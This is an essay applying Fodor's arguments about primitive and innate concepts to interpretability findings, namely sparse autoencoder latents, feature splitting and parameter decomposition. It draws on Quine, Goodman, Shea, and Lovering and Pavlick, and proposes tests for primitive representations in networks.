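Each subcomponent measures how far the incoming activation points along its vector V and writes that amount along its vector U. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

For each input, a small auxiliary network predicts the causal importance g of every subcomponent, from 0 (one can remove it without changing the output) to 1 (one cannot). Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

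m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can end up at any strength. The method minimises the change in output that this causes, the total importance, and the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. In small networks whose mechanisms the researchers knew in advance, it recovered those mechanisms. An earlier method had managed this only within a very narrow range of settings, and researchers had to tell it how many components to use per input.

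The random strengths discourage the kind of splitting seen in SAEs. Suppose a single subcomponent M handles all base64, and it is replaced with two copies, one counted as important only for letters and the other only for digits. On a letter, the digit copy has g = 0 and may be switched on at random, so the result can be up to twice as large as it should be. Giving each copy half the strength does not help, because both are then important for every token, which doubles the total importance.

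*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* scales the method up to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Besides random strengths, training now uses strengths chosen to damage the output as much as possible. It also penalises subcomponents that are important on many tokens. The decomposition has 38,912 subcomponents, and an average of 205 matter at each token. One responds to the word "it". Another helps the model attend to the tokens just before the current one. Removing it sharply reduced that attention in several attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier tokens.

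The developers repeated the decomposition with half to four times the original number of subcomponents available. In every case, between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use, with about the same sparsity and accuracy. For comparison, they trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Nearly all the transcoder latents were in use at both sizes tried, 4,000 and 32,000. The number of units in a parameter decomposition therefore does not seem to depend on the available capacity as it does in an SAE. This is the best evidence so far of a set of units that stops growing even when more are available, although an equal number does not guarantee that the units are the same.

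Other settings could still affect the list. In the earlier base64 example, let the activation be (4, 3) for letters and (4, −3) for digits. Suppose M reads only the first coordinate and so treats letters and digits alike. We can divide M exactly into two parts, which read along (½, ⅔) and (½, −⅔). The first part gives 4 for letters and 0 for digits, and the second gives 0 for letters and 4 for digits. Switching on the unneeded part at random does no harm unless other inputs also vary in the second coordinate.

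The penalty on frequent use would favour this division. For a subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens in a batch, the penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). With 500 letters and 500 digits, this expression is about 9,970 for a single subcomponent that handles both, and about 8,970 in total for two that handle one type each. The developers added the penalty because some subcomponents seemed to perform two unrelated computations and needed to be separated. But its weight could also help decide whether the list contains one unit for base64 or two. The developers say they are not confident that their choice of penalty is the best.

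Which units count as used also depends on how much error one accepts. When the developers searched for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant subcomponents, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 25.3 after 160. Removing some combinations of these subcomponents therefore changes the output a great deal. The developers reply that such combinations are extremely rare, and that a much shorter description is usually worth the small loss of accuracy. This is a sensible way to choose a description, but it means the network alone does not determine which units count as used.

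Subcomponents are also a different kind of unit from latents. A latent is supposed to correspond to something the network represents, while a subcomponent is an operation that reads one direction and writes another. Several operations can read the same representation, and one operation can respond to a mixture of representations, so a definite list of a network's operations would not automatically give us a list of its concepts.

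## Whether Fodor's argument has a definite target in a network

To apply Fodor's 1981 argument to a network, we need to know which of its concepts are primitive, and SAEs offer many candidate lists. The network's primitives are underdetermined if one list is correct but nobody can tell which, and indeterminate if nothing about the network makes one list correct and the others wrong. Fodor could accept underdetermination, because each concept would still be either primitive or not. Indeterminacy would be worse for him, because there would be no fact about whether a given concept is primitive.

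### Missing evidence and missing facts

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine relied on this distinction in his work on translation. He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is in view. She could translate the word as "rabbit" or as "undetached part of a rabbit", because whenever one is in view, so is the other. If she changes her translations of other words to match, so that "is the same as" becomes "belongs to the same animal as", both translations fit everything the speakers say.

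Quine concluded that there is no further fact about what the speakers mean for the linguist to find out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* defines his thesis as the claim that there are always alternative translations and that nothing objective in the world can decide between them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, Quine held that a description states a fact only if its being true rather than false makes a physical difference. Most statements about people's beliefs pass this test, because beliefs depend on states of the nervous system that affect what people do or would do. Quine thought a professed belief in the essential nobility of man might fail it, because there may be nothing in the person's nervous system, and so nothing in their actual or possible behaviour, that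 distinguishes the belief from lip service.

For a network, the test is whether two lists of primitives imply any physical difference. Disagreement between SAEs shows at most that the activations and the SAE's training objective don't determine a single list. The weights or the responses of later layers might still support one list over the others. SAE findings can therefore establish that a particular method leaves the primitives underdetermined. To establish indeterminacy, one would also have to show that the competing lists imply the same things about everything the network does and would do if researchers intervened on it.

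A network's primitive concepts might be indeterminate where it represents something as a perfectly smooth circle. If later layers used only the angles between points on the circle, no fact about the network would favour one pair of axes over another, because the network's own computation would be symmetric under rotation. The weekday circle is probably not such a case, since each day seems to behave as a separate state. Indeterminacy could therefore affect some of a network's representations and not others, just as Quine thought that most beliefs were factual and a few were not.

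### Colours and shapes, translated both ways

Two lists of primitive concepts can be equally expressive without sharing any primitives. Suppose a mind thinks only about objects that are red, green or blue, and circular, square or triangular. On one description, it has six primitives, one for each colour and shape, and BLUE SQUARE means BLUE AND SQUARE. On another, it has nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. BLUE SQUARE is then a single symbol without parts, and BLUE means BLUE SQUARE OR BLUE CIRCLE OR BLUE TRIANGLE.

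The six-concept list needs AND to express the combinations, and the nine-concept list needs OR to express the colours and shapes. The table shows how many different non-empty groups of objects the mind could pick out with each list.

| Available operations | Six primitives | Nine primitives |
|---|---|---|
| AND only | 15 | 9 |
| OR only | 49 | 511 |
| AND and OR | 511 | 511 |

With both AND and OR, either list can express every possible group, so the mind has the same expressive power under both descriptions. A mind with the nine primitives needs OR to form BLUE, and a mind with the six needs AND to form BLUE SQUARE.

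A network can translate combinations into colours and shapes more easily than the reverse. If exactly one of the nine combination latents is active at a time, always with strength 1, adding the strengths of the three blue ones gives 1 for blue objects and 0 for the rest. The reverse translation needs a nonlinear step, such as a neuron that fires only when the strengths of "blue" and "square" add up to more than 1, because no weighted sum of the colour and shape strengths can pick out blue squares. Suppose one gave 1 for a blue square and 0 for the other eight kinds of object. Its values for a blue square and a red circle would add up to 1, and those for a blue circle and a red square would add up to 0. But the two pairs contain the same colours and shapes, so their totals must be equal.

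The two lists share no concepts. On Fodor's 1981 argument, a mind with the six primitives can learn BLUE SQUARE but not BLUE, and the reverse is true of a mind with the nine. Switching lists therefore changes, on that argument, whether each of the 15 concepts can be learned, although the mind can express exactly the same things.

The lists are equivalent only for these nine kinds of object, because BLUE would apply to a blue pentagon and the combination of three concepts would not. Similarly, two dictionaries could describe a network's activations equally well on one collection of text but differ on another.

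### Goodman on the choice of basic terms

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point with the invented word "grue". Something is grue if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. These words seem artificial because their definitions mention a date, but someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", as "examined before the date and grue, or not examined before then and bleen". Logic alone does not make either pair basic.

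Goodman also defended the freedom to choose basic terms when building a philosophical system. Rudolf Carnap had tried to construct all concepts, including qualities such as colours, from whole momentary experiences. In *The Structure of Appearance*, Goodman started from the qualities instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) quotes the thesis from which that book developed, where he wrote that the elements "simply constitute one possible starting point". He thought it was irrelevant to the main purpose of such a system whether they are really primitive in our knowledge.

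For Fodor, though, this is the main question. Goodman was writing about the choices of someone who constructs a system of description, and researchers who train SAEs have much the same freedom. It does not follow that a mind's own primitives are a matter of choice, and Goodman's invented word "grue" suggests that they are not. Two learners could each express both "green" and "grue", but one might expect the next emerald to be green and the other might expect it to be grue. After the date in the definition of "grue", they would expect different colours, so they would differ physically despite having the same expressive power.

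### Treating the argument as a schema

Fodor could say that his argument is a schema that applies to whatever the primitives turn out to be. The 1975 conclusion would then hold for any of the equally expressive lists. We can also work out the minimum number of primitives each list must contain. With AND, OR and NOT, four yes-or-no concepts can distinguish up to 16 kinds of object, but three can distinguish only eight. A mind that can tell all nine coloured shapes apart must therefore have at least four primitives, whichever they are.

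The 1981 conclusion does not survive in this form, because it is about particular concepts such as CARBURETOR.

Rule and Piantadosi argue that even the 1975 conclusion gives us little information about human learning. They think human minds are Turing-universal, meaning that a mind with unlimited time and memory could carry out any computation a computer can. They think this partly because people can learn to use and reason about Turing-universal systems. If they are right, and concepts are computations, a human mind has no more expressive power to gain, so learning a concept can't consist in gaining expressive power.

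Because real minds have limited resources, learning can increase what they can express. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it cannot form a concept that needs six. If it names two groups of three symbols, it can form the concept by combining the two names. Fodor recognised effects of this kind but set them aside by considering minds with unlimited resources. That seems a mistake if we want to know whether actual people learn concepts.

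It is less clear what expressive power means for a neural network. In explaining Fodor's reasoning, Rule and Piantadosi note that a network's design fixes in advance which weight settings are possible, and training only selects among them. If expressive power covers everything the network could represent under some setting, training never increases it, which makes the 1975 conclusion almost trivial. Rule and Piantadosi quote the psychologist Susan Carey, who calls a similar notion of possessing a concept "unproblematic, but empty", because nobody denies that people had the potential to develop the concepts they now have.

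If expressive power instead means what the network can represent with its present weights, training can increase it. The chess network is a likely example, because SAEs could recover the board from it only after it was trained. The schema therefore establishes the 1975 conclusion for networks only in a sense that gives the conclusion very little content.

### A fact that present methods miss

A network might also have a definite list of primitives that SAEs are bad at finding. The coloured shapes show how this could happen. Suppose one network represents each object as the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, with all six directions at right angles to each other. Its nine activation vectors then span only five dimensions. Another network gives each combination its own direction, at right angles to the rest, so its nine vectors span nine dimensions.

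These networks are physically different, but an SAE with enough latents and an L1 penalty would tend to produce the same nine latents for both, because the penalty is lower when a single latent represents "blue square". SAEs would therefore miss a real difference between these networks. That would be a failure of the method, and it would be wrong to infer from it that either network had no definite structure.

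This answer is quite plausible for some representations, but it needs an account of which physical facts would make a representation primitive, and better measurements alone would not provide one. A psychologist who can't tell whether BLUE is primitive in someone's mind can blame the difficulty of observing the brain, but researchers can read every weight and activation in a network they have trained and still lack this account. The number of dimensions is not enough by itself, because the later layers of the nine-dimensional network might add up the three blue combinations and use only the sum.

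Someone who thinks there is a hidden fact should therefore say what kind of fact it is. Otherwise, the claim that there is a correct list could be compatible with everything researchers might discover about the network, and it would then fail Quine's test.

### Primitive at one level of explanation

Whether something is primitive might also depend on the level of explanation. Kaye (1993), in *Are most of our concepts innate?*, argues that a concept can be semantically primitive at one level and still be partly acquired, if some of the lower-level conditions responsible for it are acquired, as connections in the brain might be.

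Rule and Piantadosi develop a similar idea with an analogy to computers. A character in a text file is made of bits, not simpler characters. Likewise, they argue, a concept that has no other concepts as parts could be made of simpler computations, which they call subconceptual. People might then learn PAINT by combining these computations, even if every attempt to define it in words fails. Their examples include combinatory logic, in which two basic functions, S and K, are enough to construct any computation.

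They conclude that Fodor's 1981 argument fails because any concept has a description that gives it internal structure, and they point out that something primitive in one such system is a combination in another. But this shows only that a structured description exists. One could write out DACHSHUND in terms of S and K, much as one can define "green" using "grue", without showing that anybody's mind builds the concept that way.

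Rule and Piantadosi also argue that two concepts with no internal structure would be identical, so the mind could not tell them apart. A network seems to be a counterexample, because it can distinguish two representations by their directions in activation space, and a direction, like a position on the weekday circle, need not have parts. Rule and Piantadosi might count a direction as a kind of internal structure, but that would not make the representation a combination of simpler ones.

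It is still quite likely that human concepts depend on simpler computations, which would make concept learning easier to understand. But a committed nativist could then claim that these simpler computations are innate. Rule and Piantadosi quote the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who wrote that if one of his proposed primitives turned out to be learned, he would look for a deeper set. In a network, this search could end with the artificial neurons and their arithmetic, which the designers supply before training. A list of these would be definite and unlearned but would contain no concepts.

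Distinguishing levels does not help much with feature splitting, because the competing units belong to the same level. The single base64 latent and the three that replace it come from the same method and the same layer, whereas characters and bits belong to different levels. Kaye's reply to Fodor could be right, but it depends on each level having a single list of primitives.

### Possession by degrees

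Rule and Piantadosi also reject the assumption that a mind either has a concept or lacks it. They measure how far a learner possesses a concept c by

T(c) − R(c)

where T(c) is the total information needed to specify the concept and R(c) is the part that the learner must still get from its environment. They illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which takes about 587,000 bits to specify. With an ordinary keyboard, the user has to supply nearly all of this. If the program also has 19 unlabelled buttons that each insert one chapter, the user only has to put them in order, which takes about 57 bits. With a button for each of the 4,850 sentences, the order takes about 52,400 bits. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316, but this comes from using natural logarithms, which do not measure bits.) The program with sentence buttons therefore possesses about 91 per cent of the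 text. All these programs have the same expressive power, because the user can type any text on any of them.

We can compare the two lists of coloured shapes in a similar way, counting only the information needed to choose the terms. BLUE takes 2.6 bits on the six-concept list, where it is one of the six terms, and 6.4 bits on the nine-concept list, where it requires three terms and there are 84 ways to choose three from nine. BLUE SQUARE takes 3.9 bits on the first list and 3.2 on the second. On this measure, switching lists makes each concept somewhat easier or harder to reach, but no longer turns a learned concept into an unlearned one.

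This is a more realistic picture of learning, but the amounts still depend on which "buttons" the mind has. Rule and Piantadosi note that on some standard measures, changing the language of description changes T(c) by at most a constant. For a simple concept, however, that constant could be larger than T(c). If the network's primitives were indeterminate, the degree to which it possessed BLUE could be indeterminate too.

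### Latents as implementation

Fodor might dismiss all of this by arguing that latents are not concepts. He held that concepts are parts of thoughts and combine in regular ways, and nobody has shown that a latent for digits in base64 does this. If latents only describe how a network implements its concepts, one concept could correspond to one latent or to twenty, and splitting would not be evidence about which concepts are primitive.

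Fodor made a similar argument about connectionists, who say that mental representations are distributed. Shea's *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* presents it as a dilemma. If representations are distributed over neurons, this is only a claim about how the brain implements them. If they are distributed over other representations, connectionists are repeating the old claim that concepts are made of simpler ones, which Fodor thought had failed.

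The reply may well be right about many latents, especially those that respond to a single token in one kind of text. But if it defends Fodor's argument by denying that any latent is a concept, researchers can't use SAEs to show that a network has the primitives his argument needs, and would have to find its concepts another way. The reply also assumes that the argument concerns only parts of thoughts. Shea considers representations that are correct or incorrect as a whole but have no parts, such as a state that means "there is a snake on the ground", and thinks that Fodor's reasons for nativism apply equally to them. If a latent matches a representation of this kind, it still matters whether the network could have learned it.

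### New representations without earlier ones

Fodor's dilemma and his nativism both assume that psychology can explain a new representation only as a rational step from the contents of earlier ones. Shea rejects this assumption and argues that a representation can develop from things that do not represent anything. Fodor's critics have often kept part of the assumption by giving existing representations a role in producing the new one, as Laurence and Margolis do with information about dogs.

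His argument depends on the difference between carrying information and representing. A unit carries information about a property if the two are correlated, and almost everything in a network is correlated with something. Representation requires more, although philosophers disagree about what. For example, one network that classifies colours takes 12 measurements of reflected light, each written as an eight-digit binary number, so it has 96 input units. Each unit holds one digit, which means nothing without the other seven.

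Shea's main example is NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to convert English spelling into pronunciation. Before training, the activations of its hidden layer had no relevant grouping. After training, they fell into two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants, which the network used to choose the right sound. Shea finds that, on two theories of content, including Fodor's own, the hidden layer represents vowels only after training. The input represented strings of letters throughout, but the network did not define "vowel" in terms of those strings. The strings only helped cause the new groups to form.

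Shea therefore separates the units that have content in the trained network from the units that explain how the content developed. In NETtalk, patterns across the hidden layer represent vowels and consonants, while the training process adjusts connections between individual units. Fodor's dilemma assumes that these must be the same units. Shea also explains why this development is learning and not the result of something like a blow to the head. When a baby learns to recognise John's face, the process extracts statistical regularities from the sight of John, which is why the baby has to see him.

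Shea's account seems to describe NETtalk's training better than hypothesis testing does. Fodor's argument requires the learner to represent a hypothesis before confirming it. A defender of Fodor could call each setting of the network's weights a hypothesis about pronunciation, which training tests against the correct answers, but NETtalk does not represent the settings it has yet to reach. Training calculates small changes to the current weights from the errors in the output.

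Fodor's general conclusion requires a definite fact about whether the hidden layer represented anything before training, but not a definite list of primitives. If the layer represented nothing before training, every representation in it afterwards is new, however we divide them up. A finer analysis might split the vowel group into several smaller ones, but these would also be new. Interpretable latents can't establish whether the layer represented anything at the start, since SAEs also find them in networks with random weights, where they may only track correlations.

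Shea also makes the stronger claim that the new representations are primitive, and that claim does depend on their structure. The claim is easy to accept for a hidden layer that started with no representations, but harder to assess for a network that already represents many things and then learns something else.

### What an appeal to training assumes

Suppose a network already represents colours and shapes, and further training gives it a reliable response to blue squares. This is a counterexample to the 1981 version of Fodor's argument only if the new state is primitive, because that version allows for learning new concepts by combining existing ones, such as BLUE and SQUARE. If the new state is primitive on one acceptable list of the network's primitives and complex on another, neither side can use the case as evidence.

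The same requirement applies to Laurence and Margolis's account of DOG. It succeeds only if DOG really has no other concepts as parts, not just if it has none on some description. Showing that training gave a network a new primitive for base64 digits would require the same evidence about the network's structure that a follower of Fodor would need to show that the network could not have learned that primitive.

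## What a test for primitive representations would have to do

A test for primitive representations must specify what about a network would make a representation primitive. The literature on Fodor and on SAEs suggests five criteria. A primitive representation has no constituents. Its content does not depend on the contents of other representations. Later layers respond to it as a single unit. It appears whichever seed, dictionary size, text or method researchers use. Finally, it cannot be divided further because of the network itself, not the researchers' settings.

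### No constituents

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) compares connectionist networks with what it calls classical systems. Both have representations, but only classical systems require a language of thought. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition, as set out in Aydede's *Language of Thought* (1997), a classical system builds complex representations from simple ones. The content of a complex representation depends on the contents and arrangement of its parts, and the system's operations respond to that arrangement.

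Two years later, Fodor and McLaughlin added that one representation is a classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened", meaning that an instance of the part must be present whenever the whole is. Written sentences meet this condition, since nobody can write "John loves Mary" without writing "John". A primitive representation would have no such constituents.

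We could apply this to an SAE by checking which latents fire together. If SCIENTIST is a constituent of EINSTEIN, a latent for scientists should be active whenever the Einstein latent is. But Dorrell's proof rules out such pairs in an ideal dictionary with an L1 penalty. So none of its latents could be a classical constituent of another, and all of them would count as primitive, whatever the network was like.

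Looking for constituents inside the latent's direction leads to the opposite result, that nothing is primitive. If the Einstein direction is the sum of a scientist direction and a remainder, both are present whenever it is. But there are endless ways to write any vector as a sum. For example, (4, 3) is (4, 0) + (0, 3) and also (1, 5) + (3, −2). Every direction would therefore have constituents. The test needs a criterion for choosing one sum over the others.

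### Smolensky's reply

The connectionist Paul Smolensky denied that constituents have to be present as separate items. In his tensor product representations, as Aydede explains them, each word and each role in the sentence, such as subject or object, has a vector. To put a word in a role, the system multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. It then adds up the results for all the words.

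Suppose that John is (2, 1), Mary is (1, 3), the subject role is (0.6, 0.8) and the object role is (0.8, −0.6), and leave out the verb. John as subject gives (1.2, 1.6, 0.6, 0.8), Mary as object gives (0.8, −0.6, 2.4, −1.8), and the sum is (2, 1, 3, −1). None of these four numbers belongs to John or Mary alone, but a network can still recover John by combining each pair of numbers with the subject vector:

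2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1

The object vector recovers Mary in the same way. If Mary is the subject and John the object, the sum is (2.2, −0.4, 2.6, 1.8), so the representation also preserves who loves whom.

Fodor and McLaughlin objected that the representations of John and Mary are not actually present when their sum is, so they cannot cause anything. They thought the sum vector might represent a structure but does not have one. Fodor still rejected Smolensky's solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997). Smolensky's *Symbolic functions from neural computation* describes a research programme that aims to compute functions over symbols. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* holds that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that their conclusion survives Smolensky's counterexample.

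Aydede thinks it should not matter whether the parts of a representation are separately present. In his view, a network has a language of thought if it has structured representations and its operations respond to that structure, however it stores the parts. He also points out that Fodor and McLaughlin never really argue that operations cannot respond to parts that are not separately present, and mostly ask how else it could work.

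This seems right, but it means the constituents depend on how the network uses the vector. If the role vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same four numbers would break down into (2, 3) and (1, −1), and neither is the vector for John or Mary. John and Mary are the constituents only if later steps use the original role vectors. So researchers can't identify the constituents from the activations alone, and also need evidence about how later layers use those activations.

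### Independent content

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) quotes Fodor's claim that mental representations "inherit their contents from the contents of their constituents". A primitive representation has no constituents, so it must get its content some other way, such as through the lawlike connection with things in the world that Fodor proposed.

One could test whether one representation depends on another by editing a network so that its representation of scientists responded to musicians instead. If the network then treated Einstein as a musician, its representation of him would seem to depend on the one for scientists.

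A representation can depend on another without containing its content. On Laurence and Margolis's account, a child may recognise dogs by their fur even though FUR is not part of her concept DOG. If she lost the concept FUR, DOG might stop working, but that would not show that DOG was complex. In a network, nearly everything in a later layer depends on earlier layers, so researchers would need a theory of content to decide which kinds of dependence make a representation complex, and philosophers do not agree on one.

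The experiment must also change the network's own representation, because what a latent stands for depends partly on the rest of the dictionary. Dorrell shows that if an ideal dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the dog latent's direction must include some of the labrador direction, even if the network's own directions for dogs and labradors are at right angles.

### Later layers that respond to it as one thing

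Fodor also held that concepts "function as mental causes and effects". For a primitive representation, this suggests that researchers should be able to change it separately from others and that later layers should respond to it as a whole. Let u and v be the proposed parts of a representation, a the rest of the activation vector, and F some measure of the network's output. Researchers could then calculate

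F(a + u + v) − F(a + u) − F(a + v) + F(a)

If the result is zero, the effect of the two parts together is the sum of their separate effects, and F does not depend on the combination itself. Suppose F is the activation of a neuron that fires only when the strengths of "blue" and "square" add up to more than 1. If both have strength 1 and nothing else affects the neuron, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the neuron does respond to the combination.

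This would not make "blue square" primitive in the layer that feeds into the neuron, where blue and square could still be separate directions. A network can process a combination as a unit even if it represents the parts separately. The result can also be nonzero for less interesting reasons. For example, the step that turns a language model's scores into probabilities is nonlinear, so unrelated features may appear to interact.

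### Stability and an end to splitting

Stability is easier to measure, although separate runs can agree on the wrong latents or disagree about the right ones.

How much SAEs disagree can also depend on the text used to compare them. Suvorikova and colleagues compared 20 SAEs for TinyStories-1M on stories about animals and stories about families, without retraining them. All 190 pairs of SAEs disagreed more on the family stories. The difference was only about 2.6 per cent when the researchers first measured it with five SAEs, and in three larger models they could not distinguish it from zero. Still, a stability test should include more than one kind of text.

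A rule for when to stop dividing should not depend on the researchers' settings or choice of text either. Dorrell shows that this is difficult even when the activations vary along a single line, according to one quantity. With a very small L1 penalty, an ideal dictionary uses one latent if the quantity is above its minimum on fewer than half of the inputs, and two latents pointing in opposite directions if it is above its minimum more often. A representation of legal language might therefore get one latent on ordinary web pages and two on a collection of contracts.

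Real SAEs also learn opposite pairs. Sun and colleagues, whose work Dorrell describes, found them in SAEs for Gemma 2, among the latents that fire on 10 to 50 per cent of inputs. The pairs disappeared when the SAE allowed negative strengths, so their number depended on the SAE's design.

No stopping rule can avoid settings, because someone has to decide how much error to accept. A more reasonable requirement is that the list of primitives stay the same over a wide range of settings. The parameter decomposition of a small language model comes closest to meeting this so far.

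### Fodor's criteria as tests on image networks

In 1998, Fodor set out conditions for concepts, and Lovering and Pavlick turned several of them into tests. They generated simple images in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combines one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. A "dax", for example, consists of ovals with clean outlines in a horizontal layout.

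They tested five image networks, three pretrained on large collections and two not. For each network, they trained linear classifiers to identify an image's class, layout, shape and outline from the network's representation.

| Test | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Change one property of an image and check the predicted class | About 98% correct |
| Same concept in different contexts | Train a detector for a property on some classes and try it on others | About 75% correct when the detector had seen only one class per concept, and better when it had seen more |
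| Modularity | Remove one property from the representation and check the detectors for all three | Mostly passed |
| Causation | Remove one property and check the predicted class | All five networks failed |

In the causation test, removing the layout should have left the classifier guessing among three layouts, with an accuracy of about a third. Its accuracy was much higher. Removing the direction that Lovering and Pavlick identified disabled the layout detector, but the class predictions must have relied on something else.

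They suggest that a network may represent the parts and also use a separate symbol for the whole to name the class. If so, it would have a representation of "oval" but would not use it to recognise a dax. The removal method could also be at fault, since it took out only the most informative direction for each property. When they removed more directions, the predictions became worse for all three properties, including the two that should have been unaffected.

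Another possibility is that the network combines the parts gradually from layer to layer. Lovering and Pavlick found some support for this. The properties became detectable before the classes did, and the overall error rates were about what we would expect if mistakes about properties caused the mistakes about classes. But on individual images, the property detectors and the class predictions mostly made different mistakes until the last layer. This does not rule out gradual combination, because two classifiers that are both guessing will also disagree.

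Even if the networks had passed every test, that would not have shown that any concept was primitive, because Lovering and Pavlick chose the properties in advance and treated them as atomic. Their tests could show that DAX has OVAL as a part, but not that OVAL has no parts. Showing that a representation is complex requires finding only one set of parts that the network uses, whereas showing that it is primitive requires ruling out every such set.

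### Three cases

The table applies the five criteria to the latent for digits in base64, the Einstein latent, and the weekday circle treated as a single two-dimensional unit.

| Criterion | Digits in base64 | Einstein | Weekday circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constituents | Untested. The base64 latents have similar directions, but this could mean a shared part or separate primitives. | Failed, provisionally. A few general directions explain about half the variance of latents in the same dictionary. | Met, provisionally. Its two coordinates change with the choice of axes, so they are not parts. |
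| Independent content | Untested. No known experiment changes the network's general response to base64. | Untested. No known experiment changes the scientist or Germany part. | Untested. Monday's position may have a meaning only in relation to the other days. |
| Later layers respond to it as one thing | Untested. The digit latent favours different next tokens from the letter latent, but no known experiment swaps the two. | Untested. Leask and colleagues judged the parts by reconstruction and descriptions. | Met in part. Changing the position changes Mistral 7B's answers, but the days may work as separate states. |
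| Stability | Failed. One base64 latent becomes three and then many as the dictionary grows. | Untested. The parts resemble latents in smaller SAEs, but this does not show whether the Einstein latent itself would reappear. | Failed. Several models have the circle, but one method groups days with months, years and seasons. |
| Independent stopping rule | Failed. The number of base64 latents depends on the dictionary size. | Failed. The researchers chose the size of the second SAE and limited how many parts it could use. | Failed. Whether the circle counts as one feature depends on the text and on a tolerance. |

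The base64 latent meets none of the criteria, mainly because researchers have not done the relevant experiments. The two criteria it fails both concern the dictionary, so the network could still have a primitive representation of base64 digits. Einstein is a better candidate for a complex representation, if the network uses the parts that the second SAE found. The case that the weekday circle is primitive is weaker than it looks in the table, because the circle is not one unit if the days are seven separate states.

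### Testing the test

Before applying a test to a language model, researchers should check that it gives the right answers for networks whose structure they know, such as the two networks for coloured shapes. The test should classify "blue square" as complex in the network that adds a colour direction to a shape direction, and as primitive in the one that gives each combination its own direction, provided that later layers also read it that way.

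An intervention can distinguish the two networks. It subtracts the activation for a red circle from the activation for a blue circle, then adds the difference to the activation for a red square. In the network with separate colours and shapes, this gives exactly the activation for a blue square. In the other network, it gives a mixture of three directions that corresponds to no object. Researchers should then run the later layers on the result and check whether the output matches the output for a blue square. This resembles Lovering and Pavlick's test of whether a detector works on new combinations, except that it changes the activation instead of only reading it.

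The same method could work for base64. Researchers could take the average difference between activations for digits and letters in ordinary text, add it to the activation for a letter in base64, and see whether the network's predictions change to those for a base64 digit. A change would be good evidence that the network combines a general feature for base64 with a general feature for digits. If the predictions didn't change that way, the result would rule out only that pair of features.

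### Conflicts between the criteria

The criteria will not always select the same units. Common latents tend to be more stable than rare ones, so choosing by stability would favour a general latent for base64. But if Bricken and colleagues' conjecture is right, that latent only summarises narrower features, which are the real primitives. Later layers might also respond to the weekday circle as a single unit because the positions of the days depend on each other, and then the content of MONDAY would not be independent.

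The most important criterion for Fodor's 1981 argument is that a primitive representation has no constituents. Stability and a good stopping rule are reasons to trust a method, but they are not part of what it means to be primitive.

### Human concepts and degrees of primitiveness

Human concepts might do no better on these tests. Someone who had never heard of the other days of the week could hardly have the concept MONDAY. In Lovering and Pavlick's task, the most common answer from human participants matched the intended class only 63 per cent of the time. Lovering and Pavlick do not conclude that the participants lacked the concepts, since a person who mistakes a cat for a skunk may still have the concept CAT. A test for primitives should likewise allow for errors of perception.

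But Fodor's 1981 argument needs a strict standard, because it assumes that each concept either has parts or does not. If human concepts failed the test, that would be a problem for the argument, not a good reason to relax the standard.

One could instead say that primitiveness comes in degrees. A simple measure is the share of a representation's squared length that remains after subtracting its best general parts. Suppose representations A and B both have length 1. A has components of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 along three perpendicular general directions, while B has only one such component, of 0.7.

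| General parts allowed | Share of A left over | Share of B left over |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Two | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Three | 0.23 | 0.51 |

A is more primitive than B if the researcher allows one part but less primitive with two or three, so even the order can depend on how many parts the researcher allows. A measure based on effects would be better, such as the share of a representation's effect on the output that remains when researchers replace its general parts.

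A graded notion would make Fodor's 1981 conclusion much less startling. If CARBURETOR consisted mostly of concepts a person already had, she could learn most of it by combining them, and only the remainder would be a problem. Fodor could then conclude only that many lexical concepts contain something a learner cannot build from earlier concepts, not that nearly all of them are innate. His 1975 and 2008 arguments would be largely unaffected.

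A defender of Fodor could reply that the remainder must be either primitive or complex, so the original argument applies to it too. That is fair if the remainder is a concept. But the remainder might only be a mark that distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists, with no content of its own. A learner would not need to express such a mark in a hypothesis before acquiring it, so Fodor's argument would give no reason to think she could not acquire it through experience.
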